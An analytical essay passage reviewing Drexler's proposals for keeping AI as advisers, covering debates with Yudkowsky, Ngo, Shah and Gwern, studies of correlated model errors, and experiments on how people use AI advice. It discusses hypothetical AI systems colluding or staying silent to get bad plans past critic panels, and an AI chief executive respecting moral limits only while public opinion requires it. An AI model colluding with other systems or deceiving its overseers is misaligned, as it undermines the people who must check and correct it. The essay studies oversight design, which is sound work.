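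When Drexler republished the section in 2022, he added the condition that the systems communicate only through limited channels. He also clarified that he was claiming only that some workable arrangement exists in which very capable systems would not collude. His opponents hold that such systems would always collude, so an example of an arrangement that fails does not refute him.

Yudkowsky restated the objection in the comments. He saw "a certain hubris" in imagining that people could make twenty systems far more intelligent than themselves betray one another if all twenty could do better by cooperating. He argued that the systems might predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate, and would benefit from it unless their goals were almost exactly opposed. Drexler answered that nobody should dismiss a promising approach without "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky then granted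 that some possible set of twenty systems would include a defector. He also found it plausible that fairly weak systems produced by current training would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones.

A critic scored on finding faults is useful only if that score determines its behaviour. If all the systems had developed lasting goals better served by staying silent, the competition in Drexler's table would matter less. He treats this as the worst case and argues that even then, each system would recognise that others with different knowledge and opposing roles might expose it. That seems plausible for a varied group, but much less so for two copies of one model debating each other.

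Adam Jermyn, commenting on the 2022 version, thought copies were reasonably likely to collude and knew of no way to prevent it. He also objected to the standard of proof, arguing that people choosing among designs need to know which are likely to work. Drexler accepted that copies need careful treatment and that for some purposes a designer must count them as a single source of information.

*The Open Agency Model* (2023) uses a division of work that Drexler borrows from large institutions. Generative models would propose many plans in response to a prompt. Most would be discarded, with independent critics helping people to choose. The goal comes from the prompt, so people can change it by writing another prompt, without having to overcome an agent's resistance. Planners also have to write out their plans for other systems to use, and Drexler suggests rejecting any plan that is poorly explained.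 He has since cautioned against relying on people being able to understand what AI systems write to one another, even in ordinary language.

Drexler sees this arrangement as suited to building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning from execution, and less suited to driving or board games. Every role can go to a very capable general model, which answers Ngo's objection to splitting up abilities. But the argument that the systems would not collude is weaker if the same model fills every role. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that Drexler had pictured many services that people combine like tools, whereas the field came to centre on a few large models from a few companies, each running as many copies.

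### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A client could hire advisers from several companies, but their models may still resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong.

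Models can be expected to agree on some wrong answers, because some are more plausible than others. More worrying for Drexler's scheme, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When the researchers used one model to judge others, it overrated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A critic could therefore approve a bad plan and reject a better one without any intention to deceive.

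Forecasting is closer to strategic advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models behaved like "a single oracle with noise". However, the measure exaggerates their similarity because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters working independently would have perfectly correlated errors if they both answered 50% to every question. The models were also from an older generation, that of GPT-4o.

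When critics tend to make the same mistakes, a panel of them catches fewer flaws than it would if their errors were independent. This is true even if the models would never cooperate to deceive anyone, which a correlation in ordinary mistakes doesn't show they would. If one misleading plan in ten contains a flaw that all five critics overlook, at least one in ten will get through, and adding more critics with the same blind spot won't help. Drexler's condition about differing knowledge therefore matters more than the number of companies involved. A harbour engineer, a model trained on different records and a critic with access to the raw survey data might catch what five leading chatbots miss.

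Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of judge and model against known answers. A government could do some of this by putting flaws into old plans and counting how many get past every critic, though it would learn less about flaws that nobody thought to include.

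## Will leaders keep the decision?

In Section 27 of the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler argues that competition gives leaders little reason to let AI make their strategic decisions. The concern is that a company that let AI set its strategy could overtake one whose directors still studied the AI's proposals and chose among them, and that other companies might then have to copy it. This could happen even if the AI advisers were honest and had no goals of their own.

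### Drexler's premises

His argument has four premises:

1. Speed often decides tactical contests, but in strategy quality matters more than speed.
2. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its abilities without giving it control.
3. People can choose quickly from a menu of good options, or approve a plan in advance that sets out how to respond to events.
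4. Unless people are highly confident that AI systems will choose as they would want, handing over higher and higher decisions adds risk, while the benefits shrink until they are slight.

Drexler concludes that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

Drexler concedes tactical control to AI. Computers react faster than people when steering vehicles or launching defensive missiles, and an army or a trading firm that refused to use them could lose. He expects competition to drive people to let AI decide wherever it decides better, counting both speed and quality.

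Drexler uses US nuclear strategy to show how slow deliberation can be combined with a fast response. Planners have revised the strategy over decades, yet it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. He expects few events to require a completely new strategy faster than people can think, especially if leaders have already had excellent advice. For extraordinary circumstances, leaders could approve a strategy that allows great flexibility.

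The nuclear example also shows how much a tactical decision can involve. After leaders approve a counterstrike plan, someone must still judge whether an attack has begun. If leaders left that judgement to an AI system, they would have chosen the strategy but lost control over its most important use. A flexible strategy raises a similar problem, because the more it leaves open, the less leaders decide by approving it.

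Drexler makes an exception for leaders who are forced out, which he says could happen if they lose the trust of more powerful people. A chief executive answers to a board, and the board to shareholders, so the chief executive's wish to stay in charge won't matter much if the shareholders expect AI to earn them more.

### The chief executive and the board

Ngo accepted that AI could give excellent strategic advice but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. He expected companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other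 threats.

Shah replied that Ngo was right about decisions that need quick responses, but less so about strategy. He said people are risk-averse, and safety researchers were warning against giving AI control. He weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped achieve things like curing cancer and ending global poverty. He compared their role to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows after checking that they don't send him down a closed road. Shah also considered whether companies run by AI would outcompete the rest. He didn't think a human check would put the others far behind, since their AI advisers would do most of the thinking.

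Ngo thought this was the same as letting the AI act freely while a person stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI to a chief executive and the people to a board of directors. Shah answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent agent with a long-term goal.

The comparison did not reassure Ngo, who thought chief executives were about as close as people get to maximising a single measure. He thought an AI that did the job well might respect moral limits only while public opinion required it. Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but saw this as a different danger from an agent that literally maximises a long-term goal.

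A board can control an executive partly because it has other sources of information, such as auditors and the results of rival firms, and because it can hire someone else. People supervising an AI would need the same things, which is another reason to have independent advisers. But Shah's defence gives people a smaller role than Drexler does, because they only look for mistakes, while Drexler's client also makes the trade-offs. Mistakes in a strategy can also be harder to notice than a closed road is for a driver, since many are invisible until the strategy fails.

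### Whether people slow decisions down

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only inform people, partly because they are faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the overall speed. As the computer gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so replacing the person brings a larger gain.

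This could eventually affect strategy too. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 50 weeks to analyse a possible acquisition and its directors need two weeks to decide. Leaving out the directors would save less than 4% of the time. If AI cut the analysis to a day, the directors would account for 14 of the 15 days, and a rival without directors could decide fifteen times as fast. A two-week delay may still not matter for an acquisition that takes years to pay off. But if rivals began revising their strategies every few days, strategy would resemble the tactical contests in which Drexler concedes control to AI. He suggests that leaders could make a quick gut choice, but that would remove most of the deliberation along with the delay.

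Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program and picked from the moves it suggested, much as a client picks from an option menu. This helped them win for a while. But from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people came to contribute mainly by preparing openings.

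Chess suits Gwern's argument because everyone agrees on the aim, so a person who picks a weaker move gains nothing. A city choosing between a cheaper flood barrier and a safer one has to decide how much money the extra safety is worth. The chess example is therefore strong evidence about strategic questions with a single agreed measure of success, such as how to maximise profit, but weaker evidence about most questions facing a government.

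Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to look up. An agent can also match any system that only informs people, by doing nothing except inform them. This is a good argument for letting an adviser run its own searches and experiments, but the adviser can do that without carrying out the plan.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. In Gwern's account, the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. At the time, the Pentagon was still promising to keep people in the decision-making loop.

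### Formal authority and effective control

A leader has formal authority if a plan cannot go ahead without the leader's approval. Effective control also requires the ability to recognise a bad plan and change it. Drexler's prediction is mainly about formal authority, but the safety of his proposal depends on effective control.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and three clients use its advice in different ways.

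| What the client does | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% |
| Overrides 20% of cases at random, and is right in 30% of those | 78% |
| Catches and corrects half of the adviser's errors, and overrides nothing else | 95% |

All three clients have the same formal authority. Overriding changes accuracy by the share of cases overridden, multiplied by the difference between the client's accuracy and the adviser's in those cases. For the client who overrides at random, this is 20% × (30% − 90%), a loss of 12 percentage points. The client who catches errors overrides 5% of cases and gains 5 points, because the adviser is wrong and the client is right in all of them.

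Drexler's premise that handing over control to AI brings only a slight benefit depends on how well people use its advice. A company would have no reason to remove a leader who catches the AI's errors, but it would do better with the AI alone if its leader overrode the advice at random.

Leaders can also lose effective control before the advice reaches them. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how important qualifications can disappear as analysts, AI systems and managers pass an assessment along. An engineer might report that a flood barrier will work if the city dredges the river every five years. An AI system shortens the report, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the council approves the barrier without hearing about the dredging. Each step might look competent on its own. Hill's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure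 how often this happens, but the problem applies directly to option menus, which have to summarise a lot of analysis. Even if the AI system explained its advice well, somebody could later cut the explanation.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, complained that Drexler's report gave only three short paragraphs to the ways people can be unsafe. He objected to treating what people might choose to do with their new abilities as the main human problem. He wanted researchers to ask how to design the combination of people and AI to minimize the total risk. In his view, designers shouldn't start by assuming that people are safe, and AI could worsen human failings by changing people's circumstances very quickly. His criticism also applies to choices about values, even though the table's idea of a right answer may not apply to them. For example, a council can understand every column of an option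 menu and still make a choice that it later considers terrible.

### How well people use AI advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

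The outcome depended heavily on whether the AI or people did better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but when people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

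Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will find it harder to add anything as AI advisers improve. But as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in a newer analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers, limited to generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is mildly encouraging for Drexler, who wants AI to work out the consequences of each plan and people to weigh them. However,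 the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

People in one recent experiment behaved much like the client who overrides at random. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They ended up right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice. About 32% of their overrides were correct, compared with the 25% expected from overriding at random.

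Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that the AI was right equally often whether or not these assessments agreed. When they agreed, seeing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. Clients who rely on a panel of AI critics may likewise treat agreement as proof, even when it has no bearing on whether the advice is right. Written explanations raised accuracy by about three points but did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad.

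People can also trust AI too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Better advice could therefore weaken the checking that Shah relied on.

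Courts provide evidence from real government decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice to judges, reports a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out relevant information it lacked. The review also says racial bias may explain some departures from algorithmic advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in detention.

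A judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's advice may have misjudged the risk, or may accept less risk than the algorithm's designers did. Drexler wants people to keep the power to make choices like how much risk to accept. The experiments on used cars and hotel reviews can't show whether people use that power well, because each case had a correct answer. They do suggest that leaders should be wary of overruling a strong adviser's forecasts without specific evidence, even if they still choose the aims themselves.

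### Which decisions organisations hand over

A company has a clear reason to remove people from a decision only if it can tell that the AI does better without them, which is hard to establish for strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will first take over the strategic decisions where its performance is easiest to measure, even if other decisions require harder reasoning. The essay gives four conditions for delegation: frequent feedback, limited or reversible losses, a clear objective, and someone who is accountable.

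| Role | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Scans markets and summarises information | People |
| Associate | Proposes options within limits that people set | People |
| Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions, such as price changes, within rules and budgets | AI, with human oversight |
| Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments, such as mergers | AI, to the extent that the board allows |

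Drexler's advisory service would do the associate's job, but on the questions a chief executive faces. The essay reports that companies already use AI widely as an analyst, but that technical and institutional hurdles remain to using it as a chief executive. The results of a chief executive's decisions take years to arrive, and a bad decision could destroy the company.

The essay uses algorithmic trading to show how quickly this can change. Once traders had an accepted measure showing that the machines did better, competition soon led them to hand over decisions. Drexler also mentions trading, but attributes the pressure to the need for speed as well as quality. If measurement matters as much as the essay suggests, leaders can be sure of keeping slow decisions only while nobody can measure how good those decisions are. Better simulations and tests could give an AI a convincing record in strategy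 without years of waiting for results, and shareholders might then ask why a person still makes the final choice.

One study in the special issue found that machine learning models could outperform human decision makers at predictions about company acquisitions, judged by stock market reactions. But in another, a language model gave people a broader but shallower view of a strategic problem and did not improve their foresight. The first study supports delegating forecasts, though neither shows that a company would do better if AI chose its direction.

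Many small delegated decisions can also add up to a strategy. Suppose a retailer lets an AI system match its rivals' prices within a budget. If the rivals do the same, the retailer could end up in a long price war that no director chose. The directors would still have formal authority over strategy, but they would have to notice the pattern and change the rules to regain control.

By late 2026, AI agents are in wide use, mostly for delegated tasks. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, for example, AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the results with very little human involvement. The researchers had fixed the question, the criteria for including papers and the main analyses beforehand, and they checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Drexler's services include agents of this kind, so their wide use is at most weak evidence against his prediction.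 It would be much stronger evidence if a company let an AI choose its long-term aims, or commit the company to a merger without human approval.

In a 2023 review of his report, Drexler wrote that language models suggested more general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people seemed likely to develop them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more useful or safer than a set of systems with separate roles, and he attributed the continued interest in such agents partly to inertia and bragging rights. The review did not discuss Section 27, but if general agents are easy to build, a leader who wants to hand over a whole strategy won't have to assemble a special system to do it. Whether leaders keep the decision will then depend more on their own caution and on the people they answer to.
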